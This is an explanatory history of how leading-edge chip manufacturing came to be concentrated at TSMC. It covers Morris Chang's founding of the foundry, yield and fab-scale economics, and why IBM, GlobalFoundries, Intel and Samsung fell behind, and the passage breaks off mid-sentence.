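# How leading-edge AI chip fabrication became concentrated at TSMC in Taiwan

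## Why was a company that makes only other firms' chips founded in Taiwan?

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips that train and run leading AI models, but don't own factories that can make them. Nearly all of these companies hire Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer that sells no chips of its own and does most of its advanced work in Taiwan.

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory called a fab builds many copies of a chip on the wafer at once, layer by layer, and workers then cut the wafer into separate chips. Some copies always fail, and the share that works is called the yield. Processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the yield, so raising the yield from 20 to 40 percent cuts the cost of each working chip by about half.

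Chip manufacturers improve their process in generations called nodes. In the 1980s they named each node for a length in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). James's *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, a history based on cross-sections of old chips, finds that the name was a fairly reliable guide to the size of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, down to 0.25 micron. TSMC reached that node in 1998, and node names since then have been labels rather than measurements.

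An integrated manufacturer, such as Intel, designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. In 1985 nearly every chip company worked this way. A fabless company designs and sells chips but has no fab, and a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC was the first pure-play foundry, meaning one with no products of its own.

### A small designer's choices before 1987

By the mid-1980s, chip designers no longer had to work for the company that made their chips. Engineers had once cut the pattern for each layer out of plastic film by hand. Hutcheson (2017), in *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980’s*, credits design software with letting them work independently of the fab. Start-ups still had trouble paying for manufacturing, because by Hutcheson's figures the cost of a leading fab had risen from under $10 million in the 1970s to about $100 million by 1987, more than venture capitalists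 would put into a start-up.

Chip designers without their own fab had to rent time in somebody else's. The owners were integrated manufacturers, which made their own chips and were likely to compete with the designers. They rented out capacity mainly in slumps, when machines stood idle. When demand returned, they put their own chips first and dropped outside customers, because their own chips made them far more money. Hutcheson adds that some of them copied their customers' designs and sold the copies.

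When demand is high, an integrated manufacturer usually puts its own chips ahead of its customers' because they earn more than the fee for making someone else's. A pure-play foundry has no chips of its own to favor. It also has little use for a stolen design, since it has no chip business to sell it through, and a single theft would give every other customer a reason to leave. In a January 1988 speech to investors, Jim Dykes, TSMC's first chief executive, reported that when the company asked customers what they wanted, the most common answer was "My foundry should be my partner, not my competitor" (quoted in McLellan, 2018, *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today*).

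Customers still compete with one another when capacity is short. In Acquired's podcast interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), Chang said that TSMC was short of capacity almost all the time in its first 10 to 15 years and began demanding deposits. But a foundry that rations wafers has no products of its own competing for them, whereas the complaint about integrated manufacturers was that they did.

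Pooling orders also makes chips cheaper. Most of a fab's cost is fixed, so dozens of small firms can together afford a fab that none of them could fill alone. Unit cost also tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern called the learning curve. Suppose each doubling cuts unit cost by 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. A fab making all the chips for eight design firms of equal output would be three doublings ahead of a fab making chips for just one of them, so its unit cost would be about half as high (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). This assumes that lessons from making one customer's chip carry over to the next customer's, which is more plausible when the designs use the same process.

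### How Chang came to the idea

Much of this story rests on interviews that Chang gave twenty to forty years after the events, and they do not always agree.

Chang was born in China in 1931, trained at MIT and Stanford, and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments (TI), then the world's largest chipmaker. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview*, recorded in 2007, he describes working with the Boston Consulting Group on the learning curve in the late 1960s, when he ran TI's integrated-circuit business. That work led TI to cut its prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it, to win volume that would lower its costs. Many people thought this foolish. TI's circuits business became the biggest and most profitable in the world, which Chang credits equally to this pricing and to new products. In a 2024 interview, TVBS News' *Morris Chang on his legacy, TSMC journey and semiconductors*, he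 calls the curve his most significant general management strategy.

After leaving TI, Chang spent about a year as president of General Instrument, an electronics company in New York. He told Acquired that while he was there, the entrepreneur Gordon Campbell asked him for $50 million to start a chip company. Chang wanted a business plan. When he still had none three weeks later, he telephoned Campbell, who said he now needed only $5 million because he was not going to build a fab. Campbell went on to found Chips and Technologies, one of the first fabless firms.

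Taiwan recruited Chang in 1985 to run its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state-backed laboratory whose job was to bring technology into local industry. ITRI had been working on chips for a decade. It had licensed a process from the American electronics company RCA in the mid-1970s and sent engineers there to learn it, and at the end of 1977 it started a pilot fab. The fab's first manager told Taiwan Today that its yields passed those of RCA's own plants within a few years.

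Chang has given two accounts of how he arrived at the foundry idea. In the second volume of his autobiography, published in 2024, he recalls finding on his second day a request from three local chip companies that ITRI build each of them a fab. Three fabs would have cost more than $100 million, and each would have been too small to be economical, so he proposed one common fab to serve all three and any other customers. In the SEMI interview, which does not mention the three companies, he says the minister K.T. Li asked him to produce a plan for a semiconductor company within days. He reasoned by elimination that Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design, marketing and patents, and that its only possible strength was manufacturing. A foundry needed little of the other four, and he called it the "least evil" choice.

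The two accounts are compatible, since he could have been facing both the requests and pressure from the minister in the same weeks. His accounts of his foresight are harder to reconcile. In 2007 he said of the fabless industry, "I only hoped for it," but in 2025 he told Acquired, "I saw it coming." The earlier, more modest version fits the record better. He estimated that there were fewer than a hundred fabless companies before 1991, most of them struggling, and Campbell's call was at best a hint of a market.

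### The financing of 1986 and 1987

Taiwan's premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, insisted on a foreign partner that knew semiconductors. Intel, TI, Motorola and the Japanese companies Chang approached all turned him down. In a later Stanford talk, reported by the industry site SemiWiki, he named Craig Barrett, a future chief executive of Intel, among those who had refused. Only the Dutch electronics group Philips agreed to invest a significant sum. Accounts of its motive differ. Chang has said that Philips found the idea innovative and was willing to let him try it, but in his autobiography he stresses the company's wish to expand in Taiwan and please the government there. Hutcheson credits a Philips manager, Ajit Manocha, who thought the company could not keep building its own fabs.

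According to James, the government took 48.3 percent of the shares and Philips took 27.5 percent. About a dozen Taiwanese investors took the rest. In the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007), a public talk with Nvidia's chief executive, Chang said he had convinced perhaps two or three of them and the government had "coerced" the others. When the largest of these investors, who was expected to take 5 percent, tried to reduce his share to 2 or 3 percent, the premier called to ask whether he was going to support government policy.

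Other sources differ on the shares by little more than rounding. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) puts Philips at 27.6 percent, and Dykes's speech gives 48 percent for the government and 28 percent for Philips. Hutcheson calls Philips's stake the largest portion of the capital, which can be true only of the private capital.

The totals look further apart. Caixin reports $145 million raised by August 1986, Dykes's speech gives $193 million of authorised capital, and Chang remembered $220 million. The first two are probably the same sum converted at different exchange rates. TSMC's timeline gives paid-in capital of NT$1.3775 billion at the founding. If that was a first instalment of one quarter, the investors had committed NT$5.51 billion in total. That is $145 million at 38 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, roughly the rate in mid-1986, and $193 million at 28.5, roughly the rate when Dykes spoke.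 The instalment alone comes to $48 million at the later rate, which matches the start-up funding James reports. Chang's $220 million is harder to explain, but it matches the price Dykes gave for TSMC's second fab, so Chang may have been remembering that figure.

TSMC started small, in a fab leased from ITRI and the economics ministry, with capacity for 6,615 six-inch wafers in the first year. The timeline lists processes of 3.0 and 2.5 microns. Dykes said in his speech that the company was about two generations behind the best integrated manufacturers, while Chang estimated two and a half.

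### Was it the state or the business model?

On one reading, the Taiwanese state deserves the credit. The National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute* treats the creation of ITRI in 1973 as the most important part of a national effort that succeeded spectacularly. Officials chose semiconductors early in the 1970s with advice from Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at RCA. They paid for the licence and the training, and in 1980 opened a science park at Hsinchu, next to ITRI and two technical universities. TSMC got its first engineers, process and building from this programme, and nearly half its capital. Given how many chip companies refused and how local investors behaved, it is hard to see who else would have paid.

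State support also did little by itself. Chang says that over the twelve years in which ITRI worked on RCA's process, Taiwan slipped from one generation behind the leaders to two and a half, because a laboratory without commercial customers could not keep up. The government made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the National Academies found it unclear whether the results had justified the investment. The closest comparison is United Microelectronics (UMC), a chipmaker that ITRI spun off in 1980. UMC had the same parent as TSMC and a seven-year head start, and McLellan puts it at about $100 million in size by early 1988, but it became a pure-play foundry only in the 1990s. Li had asked Chang for a semiconductor company, and it was Chang who proposed that it sell no chips of its own.

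TSMC's business model alone doesn't easily explain its survival, because the customers it was meant for hardly existed in its first four years. The few fabless firms mostly used Japanese manufacturers, which they trusted more and which had better technology. TSMC lived on what Chang calls leftovers from the integrated manufacturers. The most useful of these was Intel's 1988 order for microcontrollers on a 1.5-micron process, because Intel insisted on strict production controls and its approval impressed other buyers. TSMC lost money in 1987 and 1990, and a start-up funded by ordinary venture capital might well have given up or begun selling its own chips.

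So public money explains why the company exists and why it is in Taiwan, and probably why it survived to 1991. Taiwan's weakness in chip design also mattered. A firm with good designs would have had to give up a profitable business to promise, as TSMC did, to make only other firms' chips, whereas Taiwan had very little to give up. Chang told TVBS News that if he had become head of TI, he would have built the same company there and called it "TexaSemi". He might have, but TI sold chips, so its foundry customers would still have had reason to worry about relying on a competitor.

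The market that TSMC's model was meant to serve emerged from 1991. James reports that sales rose from NT$2.2 billion in 1990 to NT$19.3 billion in 1994, and Caixin puts revenue at $1.1 billion by 1995. Some fabless companies predated TSMC, including Campbell's firm and, by Chang's own account, the wireless-chip designer Qualcomm, so Chang overstated TSMC's role when he told Huang that the fabless companies would not have started without it. TSMC did offer them room to grow. Nvidia, a designer of graphics chips, had revenue of $27 million and about 100 employees in 1997. After failing to get a call back from TSMC's local office, Huang wrote to Chang, who visited, and within two or three years Nvidia was among TSMC's five biggest customers.

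Chang cited growth on that scale as an argument against joint ventures, in which customers paid for part of a fab and received a fixed share of its output. A customer like Nvidia would have outgrown its share in months. In 2007 he said he had never thought joint ventures were a good idea, though TSMC had tried something close to one. At the groundbreaking of WaferTech, TSMC's first American fab, he welcomed chip companies as "our partners", and the heads of Altera and ISSI were among the speakers, according to a TSMC press release.

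Meanwhile, Qualcomm had been giving most of its manufacturing to IBM, an integrated manufacturer with much stronger technology than TSMC. TSMC had received very little, despite Chang's efforts to win Qualcomm's business. In 1997 or 1998, Qualcomm's purchasing chief told Chang that this would change, and its orders to TSMC grew quickly.

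## Why did most chipmakers stop developing leading-edge processes?

In the late 1990s, most large chip companies still developed their own processes. Shang-Yi Chiang, who became TSMC's head of research and development (R&D) in 1997, sat on the board of the industry research group Sematech with executives from Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Hewlett-Packard (HP). In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he recalls them asking how TSMC could develop a new generation in a year or 18 months when they all took two years. Including TSMC, at least seven companies were developing new processes then. Four were doing so at 7 nm until GlobalFoundries dropped out in August 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* listed Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the three that remained. All three are still developing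 or making 2 nm-class processes.

Chiang saw one of the early departures from inside during his 17 years at HP. Engineers there would start on a 0.5-micron process, decide before finishing it that it was out of date, and start on 0.35 micron. HP once sent a team to count the machines in TSMC's fab, and the team found that TSMC made far more wafers with fewer machines. Chiang puts the gap at about 50 percent. HP tried selling foundry services to fill its own fabs but did not get enough orders, and it cut the chip budget every year.

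### What an empty fab and a dirty wafer cost

Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at about $20 billion. Suppose a company spends that much on equipment and writes it off over five years. If the fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, or 3 million over the five years, the equipment costs about $6,700 per wafer. If it makes 15,000 a month, or 900,000 in total, the equipment costs about $22,000 per wafer.

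The company could build a smaller fab, but its cost would not fall in proportion to its output. Chiang says a 16 nm process needs about 300 pieces of equipment, some of which can handle 300 wafers an hour and others only three. A line with one of each can make only three wafers an hour, and its fastest machines sit idle nearly all the time. Buying a second slow machine doubles the output for a small fraction of the line's original cost. Cost per wafer therefore falls steeply as a fab grows, up to about 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, and then levels off. Chiang thinks a leading-edge fab needs to make at least 30,000 wafers a month to compete. He also says Samsung and TSMC pay 15 to 20 percent less than a small chipmaker for the same machines.

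Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as volume, especially for AI chips. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has A × D defects on average, and its chance of having none is Y = exp(−A × D). For example, at 0.1 defects per cm², 45 percent of AI chips measuring 8 cm² would work, compared with 90 percent of phone chips measuring 1 cm². At 0.2 defects per cm², those yields would fall to 20 percent and 82 percent.

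Doubling the defects thus makes each working AI chip about 2.2 times as expensive but raises a phone chip's cost by only a tenth. A chipmaker with twice its rival's defects and 15,000 wafers a month instead of 50,000 would spend more than seven times as much on equipment per working AI chip (3.3 × 2.2). The formula somewhat overstates the loss, because an AI chip contains many copies of the same computing unit, and makers sell some flawed chips with the faulty units switched off. Still, a process with many defects is much better suited to phone chips, which helps explain why a phone company mattered so much to TSMC.

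### How one node pays for the next

Engineers at a full fab have more wafers to learn from, so they find the causes of defects, which raises yields and lowers costs. Lower costs bring in more orders, and the profits pay for developing the next node. A company with few orders has fewer wafers to learn from and less money for R&D. In 2022 Chiang estimated that developing a leading-edge process took at least about $2 billion a year, which he thought required about $40 billion in revenue. Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung had that much revenue, and the fourth-largest company had less than $10 billion. His ratio is cautious, since it allows only 5 percent of revenue for R&D. But even at 8 percent, the share TSMC adopted in 2009, a company with $10 billion in revenue would have only $800 million to spend.

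TSMC also benefits from its old fabs. According to Acquired, it keeps them running long after it has written off the equipment, making chips that do not need the newest process. Intel has tended to convert its fabs to each new node instead.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates the strength of the learning effect from 17,089 survey responses in which fabless companies reported what they had paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The responses cover about a fifth of all wafers made for such companies. Because foundries do not publish their costs, the paper infers them from prices, using a model of demand and competition that also accounts for wages, chip complexity and differences between technologies. In the model, a supplier's costs fall with three kinds of experience: its own past output of the same technology, its own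 past output of other technologies, and other countries' past output of the same technology.

When experience includes all three parts, each doubling of it cuts cost by about 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 28). The estimate is 12 percent without foreign output, and 4.5 percent with only the supplier's own output of the same technology. A supplier learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from one made abroad, but so many more are made abroad that they probably contribute more in total.

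This weakens the idea that learning by itself shuts rivals out. If know-how spreads through equipment makers, customers and engineers who change jobs, a latecomer gets part of it free, but late. In the survey, prices for a new technology start high and fall quickly, so the first company to offer it earns the most. TSMC also seems to have set prices with the learning curve in mind, as Chang had at Texas Instruments. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwan's prices would have been about 9 percent higher if its suppliers had ignored the effect of current output on future costs, compared with 2 to 6 percent elsewhere.

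The estimate of foreign learning is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It rests on latecomers, such as China at 90 nm, having entered at lower prices than the leaders, Taiwan and Japan. The economists concede that Chinese subsidies early in production could also explain the lower prices, though they find the same pattern in other countries. The survey identifies foundries only by country, so "Taiwan" in these results means mostly TSMC but also includes UMC.

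### The 0.13-micron process

TSMC had to become a leader before it could benefit from any of this. When Chiang arrived, its R&D department had 120 people, and he was the fourth person to run it during the development of the 0.25-micron node alone. He told the Sematech board that TSMC's R&D engineers worked three shifts. Developing a node took about six rounds of making test wafers, measuring them and correcting the process, and TSMC's test wafers moved through the fab 24 hours a day, while other companies' moved for eight. Chiang admits that his claim of "three times faster" was an exaggeration, because people get less done at night.

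In 1999 IBM invited TSMC to develop the 0.13-micron process jointly. Chang told Acquired that he refused without having to think about it. TSMC would have had to send its engineers to IBM, and he expected that TSMC would lose the ability to develop its own processes. UMC, TSMC's main rival in Taiwan, accepted.

The 0.13-micron process replaced aluminium wiring with copper, which IBM had worked with for more than ten years and TSMC had no experience with. It also needed a new insulator, because closely packed wires store charge between them, which slows the signals. IBM and its partners chose a material that they spread over the wafer as a liquid. Chiang had used a different liquid insulator at 0.18 micron, which passed every test in development but proved unreliable in volume production. His team worked through Christmas and the Lunar New Year to replace it. So at 0.13 micron he chose an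 insulator from Applied Materials that engineers deposit as a vapour. IBM's material had reliability problems. By Chiang's account, TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers with both copper and the new kind of insulator.

Chiang calls this luck. The choice of insulator was partly luck, but Chang's decision to refuse kept TSMC from sharing IBM's mistake. UMC had been a close competitor in technology until then, and Chang says UMC came to seriously regret the alliance within a few years.

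### Chang's return, 28 nm and Apple

Chang stepped down as chief executive in 2005 and returned in 2009, aged 77. TSMC had poor yields at 40 nm, and he settled the resulting dispute with Nvidia by offering it more than $100 million. He also fixed R&D spending at 8 percent of revenue, in good years and bad. Before that, it was 6 or 7 percent, and the R&D director had to negotiate it every year. At Texas Instruments, Chang had repeatedly asked to raise the chip business's R&D spending from 4.8 to 5.5 percent of revenue, but his superiors always refused.

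TSMC's capital spending rose from $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year over most of the previous decade to nearly $6 billion in 2010. Most of it was for the 28 nm node, which Morris Chang's engineers and market forecasters both expected to do unusually well. The independent directors objected so strongly that they telephoned before the board meeting. Chang could not convince them and in the end asked them to let him go ahead, since he was responsible for running the company. Demand for smartphone chips then made 28 nm a success, though Chang says he hadn't foreseen how big smartphones would become.

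Apple executive Jeff Williams approached TSMC in November 2010, over dinner at Chang's home. Williams wanted a 20 nm process, which TSMC had not planned to develop, and TSMC did not have enough engineers to work on two nodes at once. Chang agreed to supply half of what Apple asked for and borrowed billions of dollars to do it.

In February 2011 Williams paused the talks for two months because Intel had approached Apple's Tim Cook. Chang went to California in March and asked Cook about it, and Cook told him not to worry, because Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry". Chang took this to mean that Intel had not learned, as TSMC had, to answer all of a foundry customer's many requests politely, including the irrational ones.

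Intel's technology was probably better than TSMC's. Chang believed in 2011 that TSMC had caught up, but Chiang, who was running R&D, told the Computer History Museum that Intel's transistors outperformed TSMC's throughout his time there. He said a project he started in 2009 to catch up had failed, which he calls one of the biggest regrets of his career. His account is more believable because it reflects badly on his own work. He also gives other reasons for Apple's growing commitment to TSMC. Apple was buying its phone processors from Samsung, a competitor in phones, and TSMC later developed a way of packaging a processor with its memory that outperformed Samsung's.

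The 20 nm order nearly backfired. Samsung, which had lost that business, went straight to the next node and won Apple's first orders for it. Chang was shocked, because he had counted on converting 80 to 90 percent of the 20 nm equipment for the next node. Williams assured him that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as its process was ready. The process was ready about half a year later, and TSMC got most of the orders.

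TSMC had nearly tripled its capital spending before Apple became a customer, and Chang says the plans for 28 nm did not include Apple. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, therefore overstated Apple's role when he argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* that Apple made TSMC a viable leading-edge foundry, and that without Apple there might still not be one. His argument is stronger for the period after 28 nm, because Apple placed large orders for small chips, which a foundry can sell profitably while a process still has too many defects for large ones.

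### Three companies that stopped

IBM gave up making chips in 2014, when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to GlobalFoundries, the former manufacturing arm of the processor company AMD, to take over IBM's fabs. IBM said it wanted to concentrate on chip research and its computer systems. Qualcomm had turned to TSMC more than 15 years earlier.

UMC stopped at 14 nm. In its January 2019 results statement, it described its strategy as "return-driven investment" with a focus on specialty processes at nodes it already had. A Digitimes interview with its two co-presidents mentions plans to improve the 14 and 12 nm processes. UMC has since partnered with Intel on a 12 nm process, which Intel will run in its American fabs, so UMC does not have to build a fab for it.

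GlobalFoundries got much closer to 7 nm. It had installed at least one EUV machine, the newest kind of equipment for printing chip patterns, and expected to finish preparing its first customers' designs for production by the end of 2018. On 27 August 2018, it put the process on hold indefinitely. GlobalFoundries (2018) explained that fewer customers were designing chips for the newest nodes because most wanted to get more out of each node. Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, reported that the company would cut 5 percent of its staff. In an extract from that report posted on Slashdot, Gary Patton, the company's chief technology officer, said the reasons were commercial and financial, not technical. In IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, he said the company had to be "sustainably profitable".

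Patton had an obvious reason to deny technical trouble, and since the process never went into production, nobody outside the company could check. The financial explanation is still believable, because with few customers at 7 nm, GlobalFoundries would have had to spread the cost of its equipment over too few wafers. On the day GlobalFoundries announced its exit, AMD announced that TSMC would make all its 7 nm processors and graphics chips. McLellan (2018) noted in *And Then There Were Three* that GlobalFoundries' exit left TSMC and Samsung as the only foundries offering 7 nm.

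GlobalFoundries may have been right about the number of customers, but those that moved to newer processes bought a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 7 nm and below accounted for 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue.

### Is the leading edge a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If leading-edge chipmaking were a natural monopoly, it would have ended up with a single producer regardless of what IBM or Intel did.

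The economics of a single fab give little support to this idea. On Chiang's figures, cost per wafer levels off well before a fab reaches 50,000 wafers a month, and the market is large enough for many fabs of that size. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it had nearly 20 fabs under construction, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Several companies could divide those fabs among themselves, and each fab would still be large enough to be efficient.

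The better argument is about R&D, because a company pays to develop a process once and can then use it in every fab. TSMC's size clearly helps here. Its total operating expenses, including R&D, were only 7.8 percent of revenue in that quarter, so it must now spend a smaller share on R&D than the 8 percent Chang once set aside. But the market has also grown. TSMC's revenue in those three months was $46.7 billion, more than Chiang thought a company needed in a whole year to develop leading-edge processes. Even if that threshold has doubled since 2022, TSMC's annual sales at this rate would be enough for two such companies.

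Three companies still develop 2 nm processes, which also counts against the strong form of the claim, but less than it seems to. Intel partly funds its fabs with processor sales, and Samsung with sales of memory chips and phones, so their survival doesn't show that three companies could survive on foundry orders alone.

The figures do indicate that the barrier to entry is very high. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about ten times what it spent in 2010 and more than six times the yearly revenue of the fourth-largest company in Chiang's comparison. Most of this pays for expanding at TSMC's pace. A newcomer could start with one fab for perhaps a third as much, but it would still need a working process and customers willing to risk their designs on it. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has risen from about 45 percent in 2010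 to 66 percent, which would normally attract competitors. Intel and Samsung were best placed to take advantage of this, since they already had the fabs, engineers and money.

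## Why did Intel and Samsung fall behind when they could afford to compete?

Intel had plenty of money when it lost its lead. In April 2018 it announced record first-quarter revenue and, on the same day, again postponed volume production of its 10 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. Samsung could fund new processes with profits from memory chips and phones. Both companies could also buy the same machines for printing chip patterns as TSMC, because the Dutch company ASML supplied all three.

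### Why DUV needs several exposures

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest lines it can print in one exposure depend on the formula

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print is kλ/NA. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, and at an NA of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nm. Chipmakers don't quite reach either limit in production.

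To print finer lines with DUV, engineers split a layer's pattern between several masks. One exposure might print every second line, and the next the lines in between. Each exposure needs its own coating, developing and etching, and each mask has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Samsung (2018) says DUV can need up to four masks for a layer that EUV prints with one. Over a whole chip, EUV reduces the number of masks by only about 20 percent in Samsung's 7 nm process, because most layers are coarse enough for a single DUV exposure.

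Suppose, for illustration, that each additional exposure ruins 1 percent of the chips. A process that prints ten layers with four exposures each instead of one has 30 additional exposures. Since 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, those exposures ruin about a quarter of its chips. The additional steps also keep each wafer in the fab longer, so engineers wait longer for the results of each test and improve the process more slowly.

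EUV avoids much of this but was very hard to build. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. For years the light was also too weak to print wafers fast enough for mass production.

### Did TSMC win by adopting EUV first?

In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares and help pay for its research (ASML, 2012). Intel joined first, and TSMC followed in August. Shang-Yi Chiang, by then TSMC's co-chief operating officer, told ASML that controlling the rising cost of wafers was one of the industry's biggest challenges. Samsung joined three weeks after TSMC, which completed the programme.

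| Company | ASML shares | Research funding | First EUV process in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% for about €2.5 billion | €829 million | Intel 4, 2023 |
| TSMC | 5% for €838 million | €276 million | N7+, second quarter of 2019 |
| Samsung | 3% for €503 million | €276 million | 7LPP, October 2018 |

Intel paid the most, but its lead in EUV funding was much smaller than its lead in total payments. ASML passed the money from the share sales on to its other shareholders. Of Intel's research funding, €553 million was for machines to process 450 mm wafers, which the industry never adopted. That left €277 million for EUV, about as much as TSMC and Samsung each gave for research in total. None of the three gained a head start from the funding, because ASML promised to make the results available to every chipmaker.

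Samsung was the first to use EUV to make processors, starting production of 7 nm wafers at its Hwaseong site in October 2018. TSMC had already begun volume production of its own 7 nm process, N7, using only DUV, and by the end of 2019 it had received more than 100 customer designs for N7. The next version, N7+, used EUV on "a few critical layers" (WikiChip Fuse, *TSMC N7+ EUV Process Starts Shipping*, 2019). TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ yields were similar to those of N7, without giving a number, and that its EUV light sources were running at more than 250 watts in daily operation. N5 followed in 2020, with EUV on more layers. Intel was the last of the three to adopt EUV. It announced high-volume production in Ireland in September 2023, after early production in Oregon (Intel, 2023).

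The order in which TSMC made its changes probably mattered more than when it adopted EUV. Samsung started EUV production months before TSMC did with N7+, which TSMC called the first "commercially available" EUV process. TSMC had first got a DUV process, N7, working well, and it won most of its 7 nm customers with DUV. It then tried EUV on a few layers of N7+, an optional variant. If N7+ had failed, customers could have stayed on N7. Samsung relied on EUV for its whole 7 nm process and did not expect to have a second EUV line until 2020.

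Qualcomm's choices fit this explanation. In February 2018, Qualcomm expected to use Samsung's EUV process for its future 5G phone chips (Qualcomm, 2018). Samsung made a mid-range 5G chip for Qualcomm, but TSMC made Qualcomm's top phone processors of the next two years on N7 and an improved DUV version of N7.

EUV did become important after 7 nm, as the Chinese foundry SMIC has found. Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China. SMIC still developed a 7 nm process with DUV, as TSMC had already done with N7. Finer processes require even more DUV exposures per layer, which makes each working chip more expensive and limits how many SMIC can produce.

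### Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes

Intel introduced a new process every two years from 1999 to 2011 and then took three years to reach 14 nm. It planned to ship its first 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018), although Tom's Hardware gives the original date as 2015. In July 2015 Intel delayed the processors by a year, blaming the difficulty of using several exposures per layer. It later delayed them to 2018 and then to 2019.

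For its 10 nm process, Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as at 14 nm. Its previous step had been 2.4 times, and Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, put the industry average at 1.5 to 2 times. Some features needed as many as six exposures. Krzanich admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much on this thing", but he also told analysts, in remarks quoted by DV Hardware, that the yield problems arose because this was Intel's last process without EUV.

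TSMC's N7 didn't use EUV either, so the lack of it can't be the whole reason Intel fell behind. Analysts cited by Electronic Design thought the foundries' 7 nm processes could compete closely with Intel's 10 nm process. TSMC had developed an intermediate 10 nm process before N7, so its engineers had fewer new problems to solve at once. Intel seems to have learned to take smaller steps, since it lowered its target for the next process to a 2.4-fold increase in density.

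That process, called 7 nm, used EUV and was also late. In July 2020 Intel (2020) announced that its first 7 nm processors would come about six months later than planned because yields were about twelve months behind its internal target. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that these processors would ship in late 2022 or early 2023. Intel renamed the process Intel 4, and it reached high-volume production in Ireland in September 2023.

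Intel's sales stayed strong through most of its manufacturing delays, which I think made the delays easier to tolerate. In the quarter when it announced the 7 nm delay, Intel's revenue rose 20 percent to $19.7 billion, and it spent $3.4 billion on R&D, including chip design.

Intel's fabs mainly made chips for Intel's own designers, who could not easily take their designs elsewhere, and the company kept selling improved 14 nm processors while its next process was delayed. A foundry that was three years late would probably have lost its customers to a rival.

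### Intel's search for outside customers

Intel had set up a foundry business, Intel Custom Foundry, by 2008. The manager who built it told SemiWiki that Intel's technical lead interested even customers who doubted that a foundry could work inside a company that sold its own chips. In 2013 he won an order from Altera, a designer of programmable chips that had been using TSMC. Altera was one of the first TSMC customers to need each new process, though not one of the largest. Morris Chang told investors that TSMC had investigated the loss and found many reasons for it. In 2015 Intel bought Altera, its best-known outside customer.

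Intel's current attempt to catch up depends on 18A, its 2 nm-class process. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on 18 November 2026 that the company had "just signed the first customer" for it. He did not name the customer, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs. Reports that Apple will use the process for Mac chips remain unconfirmed.

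Published figures for 18A's yield conflict. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a rumor that the yield had reached 85 percent, which internet users had attributed to a bank's research report. Four months later, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) gave 70 percent. The later figure deserves more weight because the July one is third-hand, but neither means much without the size of the chip. If defects land at random and 70 percent of 1 cm² chips work, only about 6 percent of 8 cm² AI chips would be free of defects (0.7⁸). If the 70 percent is for 3 cm² chips, the share would be about 39 percent.

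Intel's 18A volume is also modest. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) reported production of up to 15,000 wafers a month at both 18A sites. Even if each site makes that many, each produces at most half of what Chiang thinks a leading-edge fab needs to compete.

### Samsung's success at 14 nm and what followed

Samsung overtook TSMC once, with help from a former TSMC engineer. Liang Mong Song, a senior R&D director who had worked on TSMC's 0.13-micron process, left in 2009, a few years after the company passed him over for promotion. He taught at a Korean university linked to Samsung and joined Samsung in July 2011. Taiwanese press accounts say that more than 20 TSMC employees followed him. Liang argued for skipping the 20 nm process that Samsung was struggling to develop. The resulting 14 nm process won Samsung orders from Qualcomm and the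 Apple orders whose loss had shocked Chang.

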